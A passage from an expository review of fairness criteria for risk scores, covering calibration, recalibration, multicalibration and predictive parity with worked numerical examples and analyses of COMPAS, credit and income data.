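The two sides are equal if the court detains everyone whose $r$ is at least $t$ and releases everyone else. The court needs only the new score to do this.

A court that knew the old score and the group could repeat all of its old decisions, so the best rule cannot be worse than the old one. The new score may give the same value to people whose old scores differed, but this loses nothing, because the best decision for them is the same. The inequality holds for every $t$, so one recalibrated score serves courts that weigh the two mistakes differently. (The decisions themselves may still violate sufficiency, and requiring them to satisfy it can cost utility.)

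Suppose 50 people from each of two groups have a risk score of 0.45, but 60% of those in group 1 and 30% of those in group 2 reoffend. A court that detains people who score above 0.5 releases all 100. That decision is correct for 20 people in group 1 and 35 in group 2, so accuracy is 55%. Calibrating the score separately for each group changes it to 0.6 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2. The court then detains everyone in group 1, which is correct for 30 people, and releases everyone in group 2, which is still correct for 35. Accuracy rises to 65%.

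The mean squared error falls too. It splits into two parts,

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-r)^2] + E[(r-Y)^2],$$

and recalibration removes the first. In the example, the error falls from 0.2475 to 0.225.

But the decisions become as unequal as they are under the base-rate score. Both groups had a false-positive rate of zero when the court released everyone, and group 1's rate is now 100%.

### Acting on a calibrated score as if it were the true risk

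Among people with a calibrated score of 0.7, any decision has the same average result as it would if each of them had a risk of exactly 70%. A decision-maker who knows only the score can therefore treat it as the true risk. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. If carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without it means a loss of 0.9, it is best to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. The same rule is best for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, and their average loss will match the loss calculated from the forecast.

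The loss may still be higher than with a better forecast, since even a score that gives everyone the base rate is calibrated. The guarantee also covers only the population for which the score is calibrated. In the example, the score of 0.45 is correct for the 100 people as a whole, so releasing them is right for 55% of them, but the share is 40% in group 1 and 70% in group 2.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) proves a version of this result for a finite list of cases, without referring to true probabilities. If the predictions add up to the actual number of outcomes among all cases with the same stakes, then the sum of expected utilities equals the utility the decision-maker receives. If this holds for each of two policies, the one with the higher expected utility also yields more actual utility.

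The condition has to hold within each group of people that a policy treats alike. Suppose a tool gives all 200 defendants in the running example a score of 0.4, and a judge considers detaining the 80 whom the original score placed at 0.7 and releasing the other 120. The tool's scores imply that this policy would be right 104 times and that releasing everyone would be right 120 times. In fact, detaining the 80 would be right 152 times. The tool is calibrated for the 200 defendants together, but it predicts 32 reoffenders among those 80 when there are 56.

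A badly calibrated score can still lead to sensible decisions. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system that Wisconsin schools use to predict which students will graduate on time. Its average predictions are wrong within its risk categories, but students in the high-risk category graduate least often. A school could therefore send help to the right students and still misjudge how many of them would drop out.

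### What recalibration can recover

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, measure how much utility a decision-maker loses by using an imperfect score instead of each person's true risk. They split this loss into calibration regret, which recalibration removes, and grouping regret, which remains because people with the same score can have different risks.

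Calibration regret arises only where a wrong score changes the decision. If utility is accuracy and the court detains people who score above 0.5, the regret from a changed decision is twice the distance between the actual reoffending rate and 0.5. If people scored 0.45 reoffend 60% of the time, the court releases them and makes 0.2 fewer correct decisions per person than if it had detained them. If people scored 0.8 reoffend 60% of the time, the score is further from the actual rate, but the regret is zero because the court would also detain them at a score of 0.6.

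If the outcome rate never falls as the score rises, moving the cutoff works as well as recalibrating the score. A county using COMPAS, which overstates women's risk relative to men's, could therefore either recalibrate the scores by sex or set a separate cutoff for each sex.

Whether the ten-point loss of accuracy in the example counts as grouping regret depends on the population used for calibration. For both groups together, 0.45 is already the correct rate, so ordinary recalibration changes nothing and the whole loss is grouping regret. Calibrating each group separately removes the loss.

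Perez-Lebel and colleagues also bound the grouping regret using the variance $V$ of the true risks among people with the same score. If $m$ is the outcome rate at that score, the loss of accuracy at a cutoff of $t = 0.5$ is at most

$$\sqrt{V + (m-t)^2} - |m-t|.$$

In the example, $V$ is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and the bound is 10.8 points, close to the actual loss of 10. Their lower bound is zero, because the variance would be the same if 90% of these people had a risk of exactly 0.5 and the rest had a risk of zero, and releasing everyone would then lose nothing. For a given variance, the possible loss is largest when the score is close to the cutoff.

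They tested the decomposition on hate speech detection, with six pre-trained models, 14 datasets and 11 cutoffs. The estimated calibration regret closely tracked the utility gained from recalibration (a squared correlation of 0.88), while standard measures of calibration error hardly tracked it. The simplest method, isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, gained more utility than the newer recalibration methods.

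Retraining part of the model, or training a second model on top of it, raised utility more than any recalibration, but the slowest version took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried replacing each score with the outcome rate among people who share both that score and a region of the data. This method calibrates each group separately, but the groups are regions found by an algorithm rather than categories such as race or sex. It took less computing time than retraining but raised utility less.

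### How close ordinary training comes

As McNamara's model for Broward County illustrated, developers often get approximate calibration within groups without asking for it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, compare a score with the best possible one, which uses every recorded fact and group membership. They define the calibration gap as the average absolute difference between a person's score and the outcome rate among people with the same score and group. For squared error, they prove that

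$$\text{calibration gap} \le 4\sqrt{\text{excess error}},$$

where the excess error is the amount by which the score's mean squared error exceeds that of the best score.

The factor of 4 is unnecessary for this gap. The excess error is the average squared distance between the score and the true risk. Averaging the true risks of people with the same score and group cannot increase that distance, and an average absolute gap is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap. In the example, the excess error is 0.0225 and its square root is 0.15, the same as the gap, so the two sides are equal without the factor.

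The square root makes this guarantee weak for moderately good models, since an excess error of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the square root in the worst case.

The excess error has three sources. The developer may have too little data to find the best model of the chosen type, that type may be too simple, or the model may lack information about group membership that matters for the outcome. If the 100 people in the example have identical records apart from their group, all of the 0.0225 comes from the missing group information.

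That third source may be small in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on census records of 48,842 Americans to predict who earned more than $50,000. Leaving out sex or race made the scores only slightly less calibrated, and the confidence intervals for the groups still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The scores were also nearly calibrated for combinations of race and sex. Small groups have wide intervals, so overlap is a lenient test for them. Liu and colleagues report similar results for defendants in Broward County.

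More training data reduced the violation of sufficiency but not of separation. Liu and colleagues prove that, for the best possible score, the average separation gap is at least the unpredictable share of the outcome's variance multiplied by the average distance between the groups' base rates and the overall rate. If the original score in the running example is the best available, the bound is (0.18/0.24) × 0.1 = 0.075, which equals the score's actual gap. They conclude that calibration is a suitable fairness criterion only where one would already trust ordinary machine learning to be fair.

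### Calibration on many overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated by race and by sex and still be miscalibrated for young women with no prior arrests. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated on every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap, and the collection can include every group defined by a simple rule, such as a combination of four recorded facts.

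Their algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the average prediction is wrong, shifts those predictions and searches again. If the people in that group with that score make up a share $w$ of the population and their predictions are too low by $\delta$ on average, raising those predictions by $\delta$ lowers the mean squared error by $w\delta^2$. In the example, correcting each group lowers the error by 0.5 × 0.0225 = 0.01125. The error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

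Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any chosen set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in the set, where $\alpha$ is the permitted calibration error. Even an $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows an increase of up to 0.06, which is a third of the original score's error in the running example. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes the more favourable result that post-processing only lowers the squared error, although it makes the predictor more complex.

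Multicalibration also takes data and computing time. The number of records that the algorithm needs grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups is cheap in data, but halving the tolerance multiplies this bound by about 45, and halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, unless their structure allows a faster search.

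With limited data, multicalibration can make predictions worse. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports on a model of charity donors with a test error of 0.342. Ordinary isotonic regression lowered the error to 0.339. Three rounds of refitting with boosted trees or single decision trees raised it slightly, to 0.345–0.346, and refitting with logistic regression raised it to 0.469, the error of a model that uses no facts about the donors. All three refits reduced the measured multicalibration error, but isotonic regression reduced it more.

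The largest test so far had better results. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The method trains boosted decision trees on the recorded facts and the model's current prediction, corrects the prediction and repeats. It stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls, and it keeps the original model if the first round does not help. It improved log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, on 88.7% of more than 120 models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a simpler recalibration on 24 of 27 models.

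These figures probably overstate what calibration alone contributes. The added trees can capture patterns the original model missed, so part of the improvement may come from the extra modelling. A county court may also see smaller gains, because it has far less data than Meta.

### Merged scores

A developer can calibrate a score by correcting each value separately or by replacing several values with the average outcome rate for the people who have them. Suppose 50 people score 0.4 and 30% of them reoffend, while another 50 score 0.6 and 70% of them reoffend. Replacing the scores with 0.3 and 0.7 calibrates them and keeps the court's accuracy at 70%. Giving everyone 0.5 also calibrates the score but lowers accuracy to 50%.

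Merging people into one score reduces utility only if the cutoff lies between their risks. A developer who does not know the cutoff should therefore keep as many distinct scores as the data can support.

### When the model cannot use group membership

In the example of the 100 people who share an original score of 0.45, the court gains ten points of accuracy by treating them differently because of their group. If the law forbids that and the other records do not distinguish the groups, the court loses that gain and the score stays miscalibrated within each group.

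Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a general condition under which this happens. Like Xu, they use mutual information, written $I$, to measure how much one variable reveals about another, here in bits. For a score $S$ that depends only on the recorded facts $X$, they show that

$$I(G;Y\mid S) = I(G;S\mid Y) + I(G;Y) - I(G;S) \;\ge\; I(G;S\mid Y) + I(G;Y) - I(G;X).$$

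The left side measures how far the score violates sufficiency, and $I(G;S\mid Y)$ measures how far it violates separation. The equality comes from calculating in two ways the information that the score and outcome together contain about the group. The inequality holds because a score cannot contain more information about the group than the recorded facts it is computed from. If those facts contain less information about the group than the outcome does ($I(G;X) < I(G;Y)$), the right side is positive and no score satisfies sufficiency.

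For example, if the 100 people have identical records, those records contain no information about the group, while the outcome contains 0.067 bits. Every score based on those records therefore violates sufficiency by at least 0.067 bits. In the running example, the outcome contains 0.0303 bits about the group and the original score contains 0.1245. The score violates separation by 0.0942 bits, and 0.0942 + 0.0303 − 0.1245 = 0, as expected for a score that satisfies sufficiency.

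The theorem also limits how well data can be repaired after someone has removed information about group membership. Later processing cannot restore that information, so once too little remains, no score computed from the data can satisfy sufficiency. But real records often reveal a good deal about race or sex, and the census experiment of Liu and colleagues suggests that when they do, leaving out group membership does little harm to calibration.

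A developer who may use group membership to calibrate a score, but does not know it for everyone, can estimate it. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) adjusts predictions using estimated groups, including for about 200,000 Californians in census data. The adjustment lowers a guaranteed upper limit on how much the predictions violate multiaccuracy and multicalibration for the true groups, but the actual violation may fall by less.

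Full sufficiency is possible when group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the data. For this case, Benger and Ligett plot the smallest possible violation of sufficiency at each level of separation violation. The curve is convex and falls to zero, so starting from full sufficiency, a small loss of calibration can bring a relatively large improvement in separation.

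Two points are easy to reach in the running example. The original score satisfies sufficiency but violates separation by 0.094 bits, while a score of 0.4 for everyone satisfies separation but violates sufficiency by 0.030 bits. If the developer replaced the scores of a random half of the defendants with 0.4, the separation and sufficiency violations would be 0.047 and 0.015 bits, halfway between the two points. The curve is on or below the straight line between these points, so other scores may do better.

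The curve does not measure utility. Under the half-and-half score, accuracy would fall from 76% to 68% because the court would have to release everyone scored 0.4. Benger and Ligett note that predictors at the same point on the curve can perform differently.

### Small samples

The proof that recalibration cannot lower utility assumes that the developer knows the true rates. Suppose instead that, for the 100 people, the developer estimates each group's rate from the records of ten earlier defendants in that group. In group 1, where the true rate is 60%, the estimate falls below 50% about 17% of the time, and the court then releases people it should detain. In group 2, where the true rate is 30%, the estimate reaches 50% about 15% of the time. Accuracy averages 60%, so half of the gain disappears.

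If both groups had a rate of 45%, the old score would already be correct and recalibration could only lower accuracy. Each estimate from ten people would reach 50% about half the time, so accuracy would average 50% instead of 55%.

Scores are hardest to calibrate for small groups. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the calibration gap for a group that makes up a share $p$ of $n$ training records shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{pn}$. A group with 1% of the records needs a dataset 50 times as large to reach the same bound as a group with half of them. This limit applies to every learning method, so skipping recalibration does not avoid it.

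### Judges who keep their old cutoff

Recalibration can also make decisions worse if judges have learned to correct for a tool's errors. Suppose a tool gives 50 people a score of 0.2 and another 50 a score of 0.4, but 40% of the first group and 60% of the second reoffend. Experienced judges know the scores are too low and detain everyone with a score of at least 0.3. They are right 60% of the time, the best anyone can do with this score.

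After recalibration, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6. Judges who keep their cutoff of 0.3 now detain everyone, and accuracy falls to 50%. Moving the cutoff to 0.5 would bring it back to 60%. A county that recalibrates its tool should tell judges what has changed, because the theorem assumes that people make the best use of the new score.

### Utility calibration

Checking every possible error in a set of predictions is difficult when there are many possible outcomes, such as no arrest, arrest for a minor offence and arrest for a violent one. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, propose checking only errors that affect a particular user's utility. Let $v$ be the utility that the user expects from the prediction, given what they will do with it, and let $u$ be the utility they actually get. The utility calibration error is

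$$\sup_{I}\;\bigl|\,E[(u-v)\,\mathbf{1}\{v\in I\}]\,\bigr|,$$

which is the largest average gap between the two over any interval $I$ of expected utilities, weighted by how often $v$ falls in that interval. A court that cares only about violent crime can then ignore a tool that confuses minor arrests with no arrest.

Hegazy and colleagues prove that when a user decides by comparing $v$ with a fixed level, no adjustment that preserves the order of the values of $v$ can reduce the user's average loss by more than twice this error. Using group membership as well can reduce it further. For the 100 people with a score of 0.45, the court expects to be right 55% of the time and is, so the error is zero, but calibrating by group would raise its accuracy by ten percentage points. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, use a definition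 that also checks subgroups. Under that definition, the error here would be 0.075 for each group, because the court's accuracy in each group is 15 points away from what the score implies and each group makes up half of the total.

A low utility calibration error means that users get the utility they expect, which may still be low. The judges who kept their cutoff of 0.3 are an extreme case. With the old scores, they were right 60% of the time and the utility calibration error was 0.1. With the new scores, the error was zero, but they were right 50% of the time. Hegazy and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to let users recognize when a prediction will serve them badly.

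Errors at different steps can also cancel out. Suppose a tool predicts that 50% of defendants will be rearrested and that 20% of those arrests will be for violence, while the true figures are 40% and 25%. Both predictions are wrong, but each pair implies that 10% of defendants will be rearrested for violence, so a court that cares only about violence would find no error. Futami and colleagues therefore measure the effect on utility separately at each step, so the developer can see which prediction to correct.

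## What equally reliable decisions cost, 2019 to 2026

A calibrated score means the same thing in both groups, but the decisions a court bases on it may be more reliable for one group than the other. Chouldechova showed that such decisions can violate predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values (PPV) and equal false omission rates (FOR) across groups. Researchers have since worked out how a court could satisfy predictive parity, either by leaving some cases undecided or by treating people with the same score differently.

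### How a common cutoff breaks predictive parity

The problem doesn't appear in the running example because its score has only two values. Suppose instead that the score has three values, with 100 people in each group as before.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.9 | 30 | 5 |
| Score of 0.6 | 30 | 15 |
| Score of 0.2 | 40 | 80 |
| Base rate | 53% | 29.5% |

A court that considers both mistakes equally bad detains everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9. It detains 60 people in group 1, of whom 18 + 27 = 45 reoffend, so the PPV is 75%. It detains 20 people in group 2, of whom 13.5 reoffend on average, so the PPV is 67.5%. The FOR is 20% in both groups, because everyone the court releases has a score of 0.2. The court is right 77.25% of the time.

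Group 1's PPV is higher because half of its detainees scored 0.9, compared with a quarter in group 2. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that when the score has the same possible values in both groups, the only common cutoff guaranteed to equalize PPV is one that flags nobody below the top value. With that cutoff, the court would detain only the people scored 0.9. Both PPVs would be 90%, but the FOR would be 37% in group 1 and 26% in group 2.

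With separate cutoffs, and a lottery for people exactly at the cutoff, the court can give both groups the same PPV, anywhere between the higher base rate (53%) and the top score (90%). The option that loses the least accuracy is to keep group 1's decisions unchanged and release ten of the 15 people scored 0.6 in group 2. Both PPVs are then 75% and accuracy is 76.25%, but group 2's FOR rises to 24%. Canetti and colleagues prove that separate cutoffs cannot always equalize both PPV and FOR.

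They also object to the social effect of such cutoffs. If one group has more creditworthy people, a lender who equalizes PPVs sets a more lenient cutoff for that group and holds the disadvantaged group to a higher standard. In court, where a high score counts against a person, the group with more high scores gets the stricter treatment. In the example, everyone in group 1 with a score of 0.6 goes to jail, while two thirds of the people in group 2 with the same score go free.

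### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues propose a rule that may abstain. It has two cutoffs for each group, detains people above the upper one, releases people below the lower one and passes the cases in between to someone else, such as a judge with more time. If both groups have the same possible scores, some choice of cutoffs always equalizes PPV and FOR among the cases the rule decides. In the example, if the rule abstains only on the ten people in group 2 whom the court would otherwise have released, the PPV is 75% and the FOR 20% in both groups, and only 5% of cases are left undecided.

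A rule that abstains more often can also equalize the error rates, if the people it still decides on have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In the example, it could decide on five people scored 0.9, 15 scored 0.6 and 40 scored 0.2 in each group. Any cutoff used for both groups then gives them identical results. With a cutoff of 0.5, both have a PPV of 67.5%, an FOR of 20%, a false-positive rate of 17% and a false-negative rate of 37%.

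But this rule leaves 40% of cases undecided, and most of them are not the uncertain ones. It makes no decision for 25 of the 30 people in group 1 with a score of 0.9, or for half of the people in group 2 with a score of 0.2.

Canetti and colleagues tested both approaches on the COMPAS scores of 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. Approximately equalizing PPV and FOR required abstaining in less than 20% of cases. Equalizing all four measures required abstaining in about 36% of cases when the rule abstained only on Black defendants, and in about 25% when it abstained only on white defendants or on the same share of each group. The rules that equalized all four measures abstained most often on people with very high or very low scores. The two-cutoff rule was much stricter towards Black defendants.

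The impossibility theorems still apply to the final decisions after abstention, as Canetti and colleagues acknowledge. Even if a judge decided all 80 open cases in the example correctly, the final false-positive rates would be 14% in group 1 and 9% in group 2, and the PPVs would be 87% and 77%. The extra step may also keep a defendant in jail until another hearing.

### Why the riskiest people may go free

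Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, require a decision in every case and look for the rule with the highest utility. They begin with equal PPV alone. If $t$ is the cutoff that fits the court's costs, detaining $n$ people has a utility proportional to

$$n\,(\mathrm{PPV}-t).$$

Once the court has chosen a common PPV above $t$, it therefore does best to detain as many people in each group as it can while keeping that PPV.

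If the target is above a group's base rate, the court detains people from the highest score down until the average score of those detained (their PPV) falls to the target. If the target is below the base rate, the best rule detains everyone except some of the riskiest defendants. Even detaining the whole group would leave the average too high, so the court has to release someone, and releasing the riskiest people lowers the average fastest. In group 1, where the base rate is 53%, the court could reach a PPV of 50% by releasing seven or eight people scored 0.9 or by releasing all 30 people scored 0.6. The first option allows more detentions, so it has the higher utility.

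A decision-maker would choose such a low target only if raising it would do more damage in the other group. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a fairness criterion it lends to anyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The average chance is 39% in one group and 60% in the other. When the groups are equally large, the best rule with equal PPVs uses cutoffs of 44% for the first group and 8% for the second. When the second group is only a tenth as large as the first, the bank does better to lower the first group's cutoff to 37% and refuse everyone in the second group whose chance of repaying is *above* 84%.

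Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, found a condition under which every best rule with equal PPVs flags the people with the highest scores in each group. The condition is that, under the common cutoff that would be best without a fairness criterion, the lowest group PPV is at least as high as the highest group base rate. The three-score example meets it, with a lowest PPV of 67.5% and a highest base rate of 53%, and so do ProPublica's COMPAS counts, with 59% and 51%. If the condition fails and the less qualified group makes up enough of the population, no best rule consists of ordinary cutoffs. Zeng and colleagues advise using a different fairness criterion whenever the condition fails.

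Equal FORs lead to the mirror image of these rules, with the released people in place of the detained ones.

### COMPAS with three sets of costs

Baumann and colleagues then trained a model with 69% accuracy on ProPublica's data and calculated the best cutoffs for white defendants and for everyone else. They repeated this for courts with different views of how serious each of the two mistakes is. Each pair in the table gives the cutoff for white defendants first.

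| | Mistakes equally bad | Needless detention much worse | Missed reoffender much worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| Equal PPV | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.27, 0.05 |
| Equal FOR | 0.57, 0.47 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.16, 0.15 |

In five of the six constrained cases, white defendants get the more lenient cutoff. When needless detention is considered much worse than missing a reoffender, a court that equalizes FOR releases white defendants with a risk of up to 98% but detains others at 62% or higher. When missing a reoffender is considered much worse, a court that equalizes PPV detains almost everyone who is not white.

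That last case also fails the check by Zeng and colleagues. Without a fairness criterion, the PPVs are 42% for white defendants and 50% for other defendants, whose base rate is 49%. The best rule still detains the people with the highest scores, but only because the group of other defendants is large. Baumann and colleagues note that if that group were much smaller, the best rule would have the court release its highest-risk members.

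The results also weaken Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. This model's PPV is 92% for both groups at a cutoff of 0.85, but the groups' PPVs differ by eight points at a cutoff of 0.15. Whether a tool has equal predictive values therefore depends on the cutoff a court uses, so its developer cannot establish this once for all users.

### The attainable pairs of PPV and FOR

Full predictive parity requires the court's decisions to have the same PPV and the same FOR for both groups. Baumann and colleagues solved this problem for scores that vary continuously from 0 to 1. Real scores often take only a few values, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, by Benger and Ligett, gives an exact solution for that case.

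They first ask which pairs of PPV and FOR a court can attain in one group. If the court detains a fixed share $q$ of the group, all attainable pairs lie on a straight line, by the identity from the impossibility proofs, $p = q\cdot\mathrm{PPV} + (1-q)\cdot\mathrm{FOR}$. The line passes through the point where PPV and FOR both equal the base rate $p$, which the court reaches by detaining people at random. It gets as far from that point as possible by detaining the people with the highest scores, with a lottery among those tied at the cutoff score if necessary. It can reach every pair in between by mixing this rule with random detention.

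The extreme points for all values of $q$ together form the boundary of the attainable region. Suppose the lottery takes place at score $s$, and let $m_i$ be the share of the group with score $s_i$. Then on the boundary

$$\mathrm{PPV} = s + \frac{c}{q}, \qquad c = \sum_{s_i > s} m_i\,(s_i - s).$$

The quantity $c$ measures how far the people above the lottery score exceed it. In group 1, with the lottery at 0.6, $c$ is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Detaining 60% of the group gives a PPV of 0.6 + 0.09/0.6 = 75%, as before. Combining this formula with the identity to eliminate $q$ gives the boundary as a curve for each group:

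$$\mathrm{FOR}_1 = \frac{0.44\,\mathrm{PPV}-0.318}{\mathrm{PPV}-0.69}, \qquad \mathrm{FOR}_2 = \frac{0.28\,\mathrm{PPV}-0.177}{\mathrm{PPV}-0.615}.$$

These hold for PPVs from 75% to 90% in group 1 and from 67.5% to 90% in group 2. At lower PPVs the boundary is flat at a FOR of 20%, because the court detains everyone above the lowest score and some of the people with that score.

A pair of values for positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) satisfies predictive parity if it lies in both groups' achievable regions. Since a lower FOR is harder to reach, the boundary of this overlap follows the higher of the two groups' curves. The most accurate rule must lie on this boundary, because accuracy increases with PPV for any given number of detentions.

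Benger and Ligett's algorithm follows this boundary from left to right. It divides the range of PPVs wherever either group's formula changes, which happens when the lottery moves to another score. Within each piece, the two curves cross at most twice, at the roots of a quadratic equation, and the algorithm splits the piece there. In each resulting part, the lowest loss is either at an end or at the root of another quadratic, so the algorithm can find the exact best rule by comparing a short list of candidates. It needs only the scores, the number of people in each group with each score, and the loss assigned to each type of mistake.

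In the example, group 2's curve is higher for PPVs between 67.5% and 76.5%, and group 1's is higher above 76.5%. Accuracy rises until the curves cross and then falls, so the best rule is at the crossing.

| | Common cutoff: group 1 | Common cutoff: group 2 | Predictive parity: group 1 | Predictive parity: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people scored 0.6 whom the court detains | 100% | 100% | 82% | 27% |
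| PPV | 75% | 67.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| FOR | 20% | 20% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 9% | 27% | 3% |
| False-negative rate | 15% | 54% | 21% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 75.3% |

In this example, predictive parity lowers overall accuracy from 77.25% to 75.6%. Equalized odds would lower it to 72.2%, and demographic parity to 71.25%.

The example also qualifies a theorem by Baumann and colleagues. They state that the best rule with full predictive parity is unfair within every group but one, because it detains some people while releasing others in the same group with a higher risk. This happens when the best pair is inside one group's region rather than on its boundary. In the example, the best pair is where the two boundaries cross, and the court never releases anyone with a higher score than someone it detains in the same group. Baumann and colleagues mention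 the crossing as an exceptional case, but it need not be a rare coincidence. Here the best rule would stay at the crossing if the numbers of people changed slightly.

People with the same score still face very different treatment. At a score of 0.6, a defendant has an 82% chance of detention in group 1 and a 27% chance in group 2. No common cutoff could satisfy predictive parity in this example, even with a lottery. US judges would probably apply strict scrutiny to a rule that treats the groups differently, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect them to do with race-specific cutoffs. A developer cannot defend the rule by saying the score is calibrated, because the difference in treatment arises when the court turns the score into a decision.

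### Larger gaps in error rates

In the example, predictive parity also worsens the disparity that concerned ProPublica. The false-positive rate in group 1 is 3.5 times that in group 2 under the common cutoff and nine times under predictive parity. The gap in false-negative rates grows from 39 to 55 percentage points.

Benger and Ligett show that the same algorithm can find the rule with predictive parity that comes closest to equalized odds. They measure distance by how far each group's true-positive and false-positive rates are from those of the whole population, averaged over everyone. In the example, the closest rule is also the most accurate one with predictive parity. Its average distance is 0.17, compared with 0.14 for the common cutoff, so every rule with predictive parity in this example is further from equalized odds than the common cutoff it would replace.

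### Losses on real data

Benger and Ligett tested their method on three datasets, each with two groups. The first contained credit scores of white and Black borrowers, with repayment as the outcome. The most accurate rule without a fairness criterion had PPVs of 91% for white and 79% for Black borrowers, and FORs of 20% and 13%. The best rule with predictive parity had a PPV of 91% and a FOR of 23% in both groups, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. Most of the adjustment affected Black borrowers, whose PPV rose by 12 points because the rule approved fewer of them, including fewer who would have repaid.

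In the second test, Benger and Ligett predicted the incomes of men and women in California. They trained a model, calibrated it separately for each sex and applied the resulting rule to new data, repeating the process 100 times. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%. Calibration was not perfect on the new data, so predictive parity held only approximately, with average gaps in PPV and FOR below half a percentage point.

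For COMPAS, the best rule detains every Black defendant with a score of at least 5. No cutoff gives white defendants exactly the same PPV and FOR, but 6 comes closest. In the other two analyses of COMPAS, predictive parity, or half of it, also tended to make a court stricter with Black or non-white defendants. These defendants have high scores more often, so a common cutoff usually gives them a higher PPV, which the court can lower by detaining more of those at moderate risk.

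In their COMPAS test, Benger and Ligett gave each score the rearrest rate of all defendants with that score, whatever their race. They treated the result as calibrated within both groups, although rearrest rates at the same score differ somewhat between the groups.

ProPublica's original counts give a rough idea of what happens without this assumption. If a court knows only whether a defendant's score is low or medium-or-high, the best rule with predictive parity has a PPV of 59% and a FOR of 35% in both groups. Accuracy falls from 65% to 62%, about as much as under equalized odds. The court would detain 68% of Black defendants instead of 59%, and 18% of white defendants instead of 35%. The false-positive rate would rise from 45% to 57% for Black defendants and fall from 23% to 12% for white defendants. A rule that used all ten scores could be more accurate, but satisfying Northpointe's criterion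 exactly might still require changes this large.

### When the loss is larger or no rule exists

The small losses on credit and income data are losses of accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. A court that weighs the mistakes differently can lose much less or much more. If a missed reoffender is 2.6 times as bad as a needless detention, the best choice for the court in the three-score example is to detain everyone scored 0.6 or 0.9 and nine or ten of the people in group 1 scored 0.2. It then loses 2% of its gain over releasing everyone, compared with 9% when the mistakes are equally bad.

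Now suppose that a needless detention is four times as bad as a missed reoffender, so detention is worthwhile only above 80% risk. Without a fairness criterion, the court detains the 35 people scored 0.9. But predictive parity requires group 1's FOR to fall to group 2's, which cannot exceed group 2's base rate of 29.5%. To achieve this, the court must detain at least 17 or 18 of the people in group 1 scored 0.6, and the PPV is then at most 79%, below the 80% threshold. Every rule that satisfies predictive parity therefore does worse than releasing everyone, so the court would be better off without the score.

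Sometimes no suitable rule exists. If the 40 people in group 1 with the lowest score had a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.2, group 1's FOR would always be at least 30%, while group 2's would be at most 29.5%. In general, each group's FOR lies between its lowest score and its base rate, and its PPV lies between its base rate and its highest score. Two groups can have the same FOR and PPV only if both ranges overlap, and even then there may be no combination of FOR and PPV that both groups can achieve.

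A useless rule can still satisfy the formal definition. If the court detains everyone in group 1 and releases everyone in group 2, only group 1 has a PPV and only group 2 has an FOR, so neither value can differ between groups. Benger and Ligett classify such rules as degenerate because the decision depends only on a person's group.

Each additional group makes an overlap less likely, because the new group's region must also contain the common pair. When exact equality is impossible for more than two groups, Benger and Ligett suggest looking for rules that minimize the differences in PPV and FOR.

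## Whether calibration should come first, 2016 to 2026

A court that cannot satisfy every criterion needs a reason to prefer one. Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have debated this choice since 2016, and calibration has attracted the most support. The main objections are that a calibrated score can still discriminate, that miscalibration can be harmless, and that the recorded outcome may be biased.

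### The same meaning for everyone

The usual argument for calibration is that a score of 0.7 should mean the same thing for everyone, so that judges have no reason to adjust it by race. Pleiss and colleagues add that people may mistrust and misuse an uncalibrated score.

Specialists who build and audit risk tools have mostly settled on calibration, according to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024), a *Communications of the ACM* survey of responses to the impossibility theorems. They think a tool should give the judge accurate information and should not try to correct the injustices behind unequal base rates. Some researchers add that a court that wants more equal results should pursue them openly, through its decisions, rather than by altering the predictions.

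### People, coins and rooms

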